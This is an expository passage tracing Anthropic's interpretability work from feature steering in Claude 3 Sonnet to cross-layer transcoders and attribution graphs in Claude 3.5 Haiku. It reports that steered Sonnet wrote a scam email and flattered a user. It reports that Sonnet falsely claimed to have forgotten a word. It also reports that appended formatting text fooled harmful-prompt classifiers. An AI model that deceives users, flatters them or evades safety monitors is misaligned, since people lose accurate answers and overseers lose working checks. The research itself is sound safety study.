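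When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had labeled the feature by looking at text that activates it. The clamping experiment used a prompt where the feature was inactive, so it could have shown that the label was wrong.

Still, such a value would never occur in normal use. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, while values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that a concept normally activates several related features at once, so changing only one requires a more extreme value. The experiment shows that this direction can make Sonnet talk about the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does on an ordinary prompt.

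### Abstract features and intermediate steps

The researchers looked for more abstract features in computer code, where errors are easier to define precisely. One feature fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in walking directions. It also fired on division by zero and invalid arguments. When the researchers clamped the feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

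Another feature fired on functions that add numbers, including one that only called another function to do the adding. When the researchers clamped this feature to five times its maximum activation on code that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

Most of the autoencoder's features were not copies of single neurons from earlier layers, which researchers could have studied without an autoencoder. In a random sample from the 1M dictionary, 82% of features had a correlation of 0.3 or less with even their best-matching neuron. The researchers also scored 100 random features and 100 random neurons on the automated interpretability test from 2023, and the features scored significantly higher on average.

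Another experiment tested features at their normal strength. The researchers gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly continues with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far this lowered the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features did not.

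Zeroing features this way takes a separate run for each one. The researchers therefore also used a cheaper estimate, called attribution:

attribution of feature i = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient of the logit difference, which shows how a small change to the residual stream would change that difference. On two prompts, attribution correlated with the measured effects at about 0.81, while a feature's activation strength correlated with them at 0.12. The California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt, so a researcher reading down a list of active features would probably have missed it. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

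### High scores from random networks

The comparison with neurons relied on automated interpretability scores, but the team's own shuffled model had scored well on the same kind of test in 2023. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; an earlier version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

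A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given text with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks correctly showed where the feature fired. In the largest model studied, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

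Heap and colleagues suggested that either text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve, or random layers add such structure themselves, but they left the question open. They also found that entropy separated trained models from random ones. If p(t) is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy −Σ p(t) log p(t) is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and higher for one that fires on many. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

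Heap and colleagues wrote that the team's 2023 scores had effectively distinguished random from trained one-layer models. This is true of the test on output tokens and of Jermyn's ratings, but not of the activation test.

So the high scores of Sonnet's features do not show that Sonnet learned them, but this problem affects the other evidence less. A random network would not be expected to represent a bridge the same way in Greek and Korean, and steering it could not produce a coherent change of subject because its output is meaningless to begin with. Heap and colleagues called the usual metrics useful but insufficient. They did not recommend giving up on autoencoders, but argued that researchers should routinely run random networks as a baseline.

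### What the safety-related features established

Templeton and colleagues also found features for insecure code, backdoors, slurs, flattery, deception, power-seeking, scam emails and biological weapons. Clamping them changed Sonnet's behaviour to match. With a flattery feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called a user an unmatched genius after they claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". With the scam email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email instead of refusing.

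One case study came closer to a practical use. When a user asked Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget on request. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. Clamping the feature to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

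These experiments show that researchers can find such features in a production model, often with only a prompt or two, and use them to change its output. They do not show that Sonnet is deceptive or dangerous, since any capable model has to represent deception, as the team had noted in 2022. When the researchers asked Sonnet about itself, features for ghosts, confinement and AI that threatens humanity became active. The researchers warned against reading goals or consciousness into this, since Sonnet might use a feature for harmful AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

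Anyone using features for safety monitoring would also need to know how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. The researchers had trouble measuring this because they needed an unbiased sample of text about each concept. In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Nicholas Turner, Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search 160,000 snippets for each of four concepts. They found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The team's loose labels did not describe the features perfectly, and some evidence suggested that several features together covered a broad topic.

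It was also unclear whether finding these directions required a dictionary. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. The researchers tried this in seven cases and found it about as effective as feature steering in two and unsuccessful in five. However, they had chosen cases where feature steering worked and gave the simpler method only a few examples, so they left a rigorous comparison to future work.

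### Features as classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether features help detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained one classifier on feature activations and another directly on the model's activations, using synthetic prompts for both. They worked with an 18-layer model and Sonnet, and trained the autoencoders on extra biology text.

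The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, the feature classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original synthetic prompts. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier scored slightly higher in the Sonnet experiment.

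Taking each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt worked better on synthetic data, while using only the last token worked better on human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where performance mattered most.

Features had a clearer advantage in finding faults in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which happened to be more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. The researchers wrote three endings in this style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers then rated almost all 900 as harmless. Endings based on the raw-activation classifier, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had much less effect. The feature had exposed a weakness in both classifiers that would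 have been hard to find by inspecting the raw-activation one.

Later work on such monitors gave mixed results. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that classifiers based on sparse autoencoders outperformed those based on raw activations when inference compute was limited. When more compute was available, it recommended prompting the model about the monitoring task and training a classifier on the resulting activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders in 2025. When Anthropic looked for safety classifiers that used less compute that year, the methods it evaluated were partial fine-tuning and linear classifiers on a model's activations. Its best method added only one layer's worth of compute and slightly outperformed a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%.

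### Missing features and "dark matter"

Even the 34M dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. To see what determined whether a concept had a feature, they checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones did not.

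A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred slightly less often than once in N tokens, where N is the number of live features. Finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would therefore probably take about a billion live features. Features may still capture a concept in combination when it has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

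Templeton and colleagues reasoned that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on the number of features times the number of training steps, so it would grow with the square of the number of features. A hundred times as many features would take 10,000 times as much compute. They expected that finding all of Sonnet's features with their method at the time would take much more compute than training Sonnet had.

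In the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah called such rare features a possible "dark matter" of neural networks. The dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found. Most features might therefore be too rare for any feasible dictionary to capture, unless someone found a far more efficient method.

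Rare features may account for some of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but probably not all of it. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that the dictionary does contain, which leaves part of each in the reconstruction error. This could explain a surprising result in the October classifier experiments, where a classifier trained only on the error did about as well as one trained on features. Bricken and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

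Olah's July notes also relaxed the team's definition of a feature. Outside researchers had described features that seemed to need more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week so that midnight on Tuesday is a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. Olah decided that the important properties were that features add together and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A feature could then be a continuous family of directions rather than a single one, and most of the team's methods could handle this with little change.

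### Five hurdles

In the same bulletin, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. After the progress on dictionary learning, he listed five others that stood between the team and a mechanistic understanding of a whole network. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already raised all five as limitations:

1. Missing features. Dictionaries leave out many features, especially rare ones.
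2. Cross-layer superposition. If several layers each compute part of a feature, an autoencoder in the middle of the model misses whatever later layers add.
3. Attention superposition. A model may spread one attention pattern or copying operation over several heads, in which case a single head is no more a natural unit than a polysemantic neuron is.
4. Interference weights. Features that overlap have connections between them that serve no purpose.
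5. Zooming out. A complete map of millions of features and their connections would still be too large for anyone to understand without some larger structure.

Olah was optimistic because researchers could work on these problems in parallel, whereas superposition had often blocked everything that came after it.

Interference weights, which are accidental connections, had the most direct influence on what the team did next. They were already present in the toy networks of 2022. With millions of features, they could greatly outnumber the useful connections, and the weights alone do not show which connections are useful.

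The researchers could avoid much of this problem by analysing one prompt at a time, because a connection from an inactive feature has no effect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) later wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights had been their primary motivation for studying attribution graphs.

The Kobe Bryant experiment had already used attribution on a single prompt, but only from one layer to the output. It showed that the Los Angeles and California features both affected the answer, but not whether one had helped produce the other. To find out, the researchers needed features at several layers and a way to follow their effects through the MLP layers in between. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one point in the model, so it doesn't show how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Templeton and colleagues already wanted to use transcoders,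 which learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, but did not yet know how to reconcile them with cross-layer superposition.

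## Late 2024 to March 2025: transcoders and attribution graphs

To find out whether the Los Angeles feature in the Kobe Bryant prompt helped activate the California feature, researchers could train one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and another on the stream after it. This would give them features on each side of the layer, but the layer's neurons would still lie in between. A change along the Los Angeles direction alters the inputs of many neurons. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function, and their outputs add up to some change along the California direction. The size of that change depends on the rest of the prompt, because a neuron whose input other features have already pushed well below zero hardly responds to the Los Angeles feature.

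The researchers could include every neuron in the circuit, but it would be far too large to understand. They could instead measure the effect of a small change, as the team did with its attribution formula in 2024, but the result would hold only near the input being studied. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argued in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that circuit analysis with such features either gives intractably large circuits or fails to separate what a model does on one input from what it does in general.

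### Transcoders

Their solution was to replace the MLP layer. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input x and learns to predict the layer's output, MLP(x). If zᵢ is the activation of feature i and ŷ is the prediction, the loss is

L = ‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses this form and applies the method to models of cell biology. A trained transcoder is an MLP layer that is wider than the original and has only a few features active at a time.

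Suppose that feature i in an early layer has the output direction dᵢ, and feature j in a later layer has the input weights wⱼ. Through the residual stream, feature i then contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

to the input of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a virtual weight, like those the team computed for attention heads in 2021, and it is the same for every prompt.

Jacob Dunefsky of Yale, Philippe Chlenski of Columbia and Neel Nanda trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. The researchers also used them to study GPT-2 small's "greater than" circuit, which others had already investigated. Anthropic's team later adopted their method for computing connections almost unchanged. It also named Ge and colleagues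 as another group that had built similar graphs for single prompts.

A transcoder redoes a layer's computation, so it could arrive at the right output in a different way from the original layer. Sparse autoencoders do not carry this risk because they only describe activations that the model has already computed.

### Crosscoders

A transcoder for each layer does not solve cross-layer superposition. The team's first answer was the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) presented in October as preliminary work in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They pointed out that two neighbouring layers of a transformer are almost parallel branches, since both add their outputs to the same residual stream. A model with more layers than a computation has steps can spread one step over two layers.

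Features that persist across layers are a separate problem. In a hypothetical example from the note, features 1 and 2 are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer would find 13 features, and many of the causal arrows would only link a feature to itself in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, connected by two arrows.

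A basic crosscoder computes a single list of feature activations f from the activations aₗ of all layers, and then reconstructs every layer from that list:

- f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)
- âₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

Eₗ and Dₗ are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer l. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers, plus a penalty for each feature equal to its activation times the sum of the lengths of its directions across layers.

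Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its features needs weights for all 18 layers, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder took about twice as much compute as the autoencoders to reach a given loss. Its clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once, because it could represent with one feature what the autoencoders represented separately in every layer.

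Most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers before and after. This fits cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues noted that the same pattern could also arise if one layer produced a feature and the next simply amplified it. Many features also changed direction from layer to layer. A crosscoder treats features in two layers as the same if they activate on the same inputs, so the team had again loosened the link between a feature and a direction.

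The researchers also trained crosscoders on two models at once to find differences between them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that features exclusive to one model tended to be polysemantic and to activate often, which made them hard to interpret.

The basic design is flawed for studying circuits because its features take input from all layers, including late ones, so they cannot represent steps that happen in order. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried versions in which each feature takes input from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones. They called one version, whose features predict the outputs of MLP layers, a cross-layer transcoder. They warned at the time that the causal account from such a tool "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

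### The cross-layer transcoder

Five months later, on 27 March 2025, the team published the full method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model.

Let xˡ be the residual stream at layer l, and yˡ the true output of that layer's MLP. The CLT computes

- feature activations: aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)
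- predicted MLP output: ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏ→ˡaᵏ, summed over all layers k from the first up to l

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Each feature has one set of encoder weights and a separate decoder direction for every layer it can write to, so a feature in layer 3 can contribute to the predicted outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. The researchers train all layers together to minimise

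L = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

where dᵢˡ joins all decoder directions of feature i into one long vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The penalty for a strongly active feature is therefore barely higher than for a moderately active one, whereas the older L1 penalty kept growing with the activation.

One reason to let features span layers is that the length of the residual stream's vector grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many models, including the team's 18-layer one. Models also rescale the vector before each layer, so anything written early becomes fainter unless later layers amplify it. Separate transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a CLT can assign every round to the original feature.

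The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Its reconstruction error was about twice as high even though it used more features per token.

### The replacement model and its local version

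To build the replacement model, the researchers run the original model but overwrite each MLP layer's output with the CLT's prediction. Attention works as usual. This is a hard test of the CLT because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model gave the same top next-token prediction as the original 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time is not a reliable way to study it on any particular prompt.

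For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model with two further changes:

- They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values from the original model's run on that prompt.
- At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. This difference is the error term, and it stays constant.

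The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt by construction. The match would be exact even if the CLT predicted zero every time, because the error terms would then contain the whole output of every MLP layer. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones or that the original model would respond to a change in the same way.

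These changes make the input to each feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature's output can reach a later feature directly through the residual stream or through attention heads. Fixing the attention patterns makes the heads' contribution linear, as in the team's 2021 analysis, and fixing the rescaling factors makes the rescaling before each layer linear. The CLT features and error terms replace the MLP layers' nonlinear functions, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

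### How an edge weight is computed

An attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The researchers include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

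A(s→t) = aₛ × Σₗ (dₛˡ)ᵀ Jˡ eₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛˡ is the direction it writes to layer l, and eₜ contains the target's encoder weights. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The matrix Jˡ describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer l affects the stream at the target. It adds up every route through attention heads and the residual stream, with attention and rescaling fixed. The researchers run one backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, for each target node and block the gradient at every nonlinear step. This gives them the total without listing the routes.

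Take an invented target feature T in layer 5 with a threshold of 1. It has three inputs:

- Feature P in layer 2 has an activation of 3. Per unit of activation, what it writes to layers 2, 3 and 4 adds 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 to T's input. The total weight is 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- Feature Q in layer 4 has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4, so its edge is −0.8.
- An error node in layer 3 contributes 0.6.

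T's input is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.3. This is above the threshold, so T has an activation of 1.3. If P has no effect on Q, the graph predicts the following when a researcher changes only P:

| Activation of P | P's edge to T | Input to T | Activation of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 (original) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −1.7 | 0 |

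Reducing P from 3 to 2 lowers T's input by only 0.5, but that switches T off. If T raises the logit of an output token by 0.8 per unit, its edge to that token is 1.04, and the graph predicts that the logit will fall by 1.04 when T switches off.

In the local replacement model, these predictions are simple arithmetic, but the original model could behave differently. The error node's 0.6 stands for something the real MLP layer computed from its input, and that input changes when P changes. Removing P might also activate a feature that was inactive on this prompt and so has no node in the graph.

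### Pruning and grouping

Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers replace every edge weight with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. For T, the absolute values 1.5, 0.8 and 0.6 become shares of 52%, 28% and 21%, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Multiplying shares along a path gives its strength. If A is the matrix of all these shares, then

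B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of paths of every length between any two nodes. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

By default, the researchers keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves one edge in 500. They chose these thresholds by hand and described them as arbitrary. In one acronym prompt, the choice made a large difference to the size of the graph:

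| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from error terms and deleted nodes. Taking absolute values means a feature that strongly suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it, so pruning doesn't discard suppression between active features.

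A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers grouped features with similar roles on the prompt into supernodes. Three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can become one supernode if all that matters is that the word begins with D. The researchers tried to automate this by clustering, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. They also included a polysemantic feature in a supernode if one of its meanings fitted. For example, their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him.

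This is the most subjective part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, and left readers to judge that from the published graphs. They also did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams covered, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting features.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it there. They call their usual procedure constrained patching:

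1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer.
2. They choose a feature, a new activation for it, and a last layer for the intervention.
3. They run the model again. Up to the chosen layer, they set each MLP output to its recorded value plus the change in the feature's activation times its decoder direction for that layer.
4. After the chosen layer, the original model runs normally, except that attention patterns stay fixed.

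Fixing the MLP outputs in advance avoids counting a feature's effect twice, which could happen with the simpler method of adding the feature's direction at each layer as the model runs. For example, a CLT feature might write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the activity in layer 2 may cause the activity in layer 3.

The procedure also makes part of the test trivial. If a researcher sets P to zero and ends the intervention at layer 4, the change to T's input is calculated with fixed weights, so it will match the graph almost regardless of how the original model works. The test is informative about later effects, such as whether the drop in T lowers the token's logit once real MLP layers are running again. Ameisen and colleagues likewise wrote that the experiments really test these "knock-on effects".

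### The acronym case

The team's introductory example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG" at 99.2% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" promote features that the team labelled "say D_" because they make the model produce something starting with D. Features for "Analytics" promote "say _A", and those for "Group" promote "say _G". Attention heads carry the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where later layers combine it in features for "say DA_" and "say DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym that already has its N.

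The individual weights fit this summary less neatly. In the interactive graph published with *Circuit Tracing*, the three strongest inputs to one "say DA_" feature are a "digital" feature (0.098), an "analyses" feature (0.083) and an error node (0.071), which represents something the method leaves unexplained. The largest input to the "say DAG" feature is negative (−0.153) and comes from a feature for the letter n at the start of a word.

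To test the "Group" path, the researchers multiplied the activations of its features by −1. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" became the most likely completion at 85%. The next candidates were "DAM", "DAN", "DA" and "DAQ". The model had lost the final G but still tended to produce D and A, as expected if the letters have separate paths. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "say DA_".

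The graph also shows that the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. An intervention that extends through those layers holds their MLP outputs fixed, which blocks the later steps. As an intervention is extended to later layers, its effect should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink, which is roughly what happened.

Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the output until the researchers multiplied its activation by −5. They attributed this to the supernode containing only one feature, while "say D_" contained six. For each supernode, they also chose the range of layers that suppressed the output most. These choices make it easier for a test to succeed. The switch to "ADA" is still convincing, because the strength of an intervention does not by itself explain why the model kept the right letters.

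The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mainly affects where heads attend. The graph cannot show this effect because it takes attention patterns as given, including OV circuits but not QK circuits.

In a second case, the same model used two parallel paths to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general, while "Michael Jordan" promoted basketball and suppressed football. Suppressing the features in either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path, as expected from the graph.

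### Why the graphs cover one prompt

The researchers also looked at virtual weights, the connections between features that hold for all prompts, and found the interference weights that had worried Olah in 2024. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the strongest virtual weights linked it to features for base64, car design and peptides, among others.

To filter out such accidental connections, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features were active together. Billiards, blackjack, sudoku and bingo now appeared near the top. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top because their features were often active together. The correction also handled suppression badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection looks like interference.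 Limiting a graph to one prompt avoids most interference weights, but the graph then omits any features the model suppressed.

### How the method scored

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with a separate transcoder for each layer and with the model's own neurons after setting weak activations to zero. CLTs matched the original model's top token more often than either alternative and did better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. Both types of transcoder clearly outperformed the neurons.

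Graphs from CLTs were also simpler and left less to error nodes. The researchers published these scores for individual prompts, using dictionaries of 10 million features:

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, a capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness, a sentence from a patent document | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, the same sentence | 0.61 | 0.37 |

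The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. It is stricter than completeness because one unexplained step excludes the whole path. The per-layer graph explained most individual steps about as well, but its paths were longer, so each had more steps that could be unexplained.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may be wrong. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The CLT graph reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to features in layer 1 and no longer showed the mutual reinforcement. If the original model does repeat and reinforce these features, the simpler graph misdescribes it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn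 Unfaithful Circuits* later demonstrated a related failure in a toy model whose true circuit was known.

CLTs need more decoder weights than per-layer transcoders, by a factor of about half the number of layers. The researchers estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on a single H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. They found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, but expected per-layer transcoders, which take less compute, to give useful results too. Outside researchers can now use either through *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes the graphs and runs interventions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google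 DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

To test how well the graphs predicted what the original model would do, the researchers removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with these effects, so the two rankings agreed fairly well. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did, which supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep. Because part of each feature-to-feature effect follows from the fixed weights, 0.72 probably overstates how well the graph describes longer chains.

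In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the resulting shifts in activations layer by layer. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An appendix gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest dictionary. The agreement declined with every further layer, and the shifts diverged more in size than in direction. Although larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, they were slightly less faithful to the original model in this test.

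The interventions in the case studies could succeed despite these results because they were a much less demanding test of the graphs. The researchers changed whole groups of features, usually by a large amount, and checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. A graph can pass such a test and still be wrong about how much one feature affects another ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that their circuits might be accurate "at a very coarse level", and suggested training CLTs directly for faithfulness as one way to improve them.

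## 2025 to 2026: what attribution graphs explained and where they failed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the team's circuit-tracing method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team published the paper and the method on the same day, 27 March 2025. The researchers labelled and grouped the features in each graph before measuring what an intervention did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

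### Recalling a fact in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin and a longer route through Texas. On the longer route, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, while the word "capital" promoted features that make the model name a capital. The Texas and capital features then both promoted features for saying "Austin".

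The researchers suppressed each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". In the swaps that needed a stronger intervention, the new place was not a US state.

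The swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Sacramento". It doesn't show how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline between the two lines. At that point, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the second line to select "rabbit".

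To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku chose wording that could lead to "habit".

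In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and Haiku ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green". So features at the newline can control how the next line ends. It is less clear how often Haiku plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the cross-layer transcoder had no feature for the planned word or Haiku had not planned one.

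### Adding two numbers

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph split into two paths. On one, features for approximate sizes led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to features for sums ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school (adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens) instead of the one in the graph.

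The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. This was a harder test than changing the answer to a sum, because the researchers had identified the feature on plain addition problems and then correctly predicted its effect in a bibliography.

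### One prompt in four

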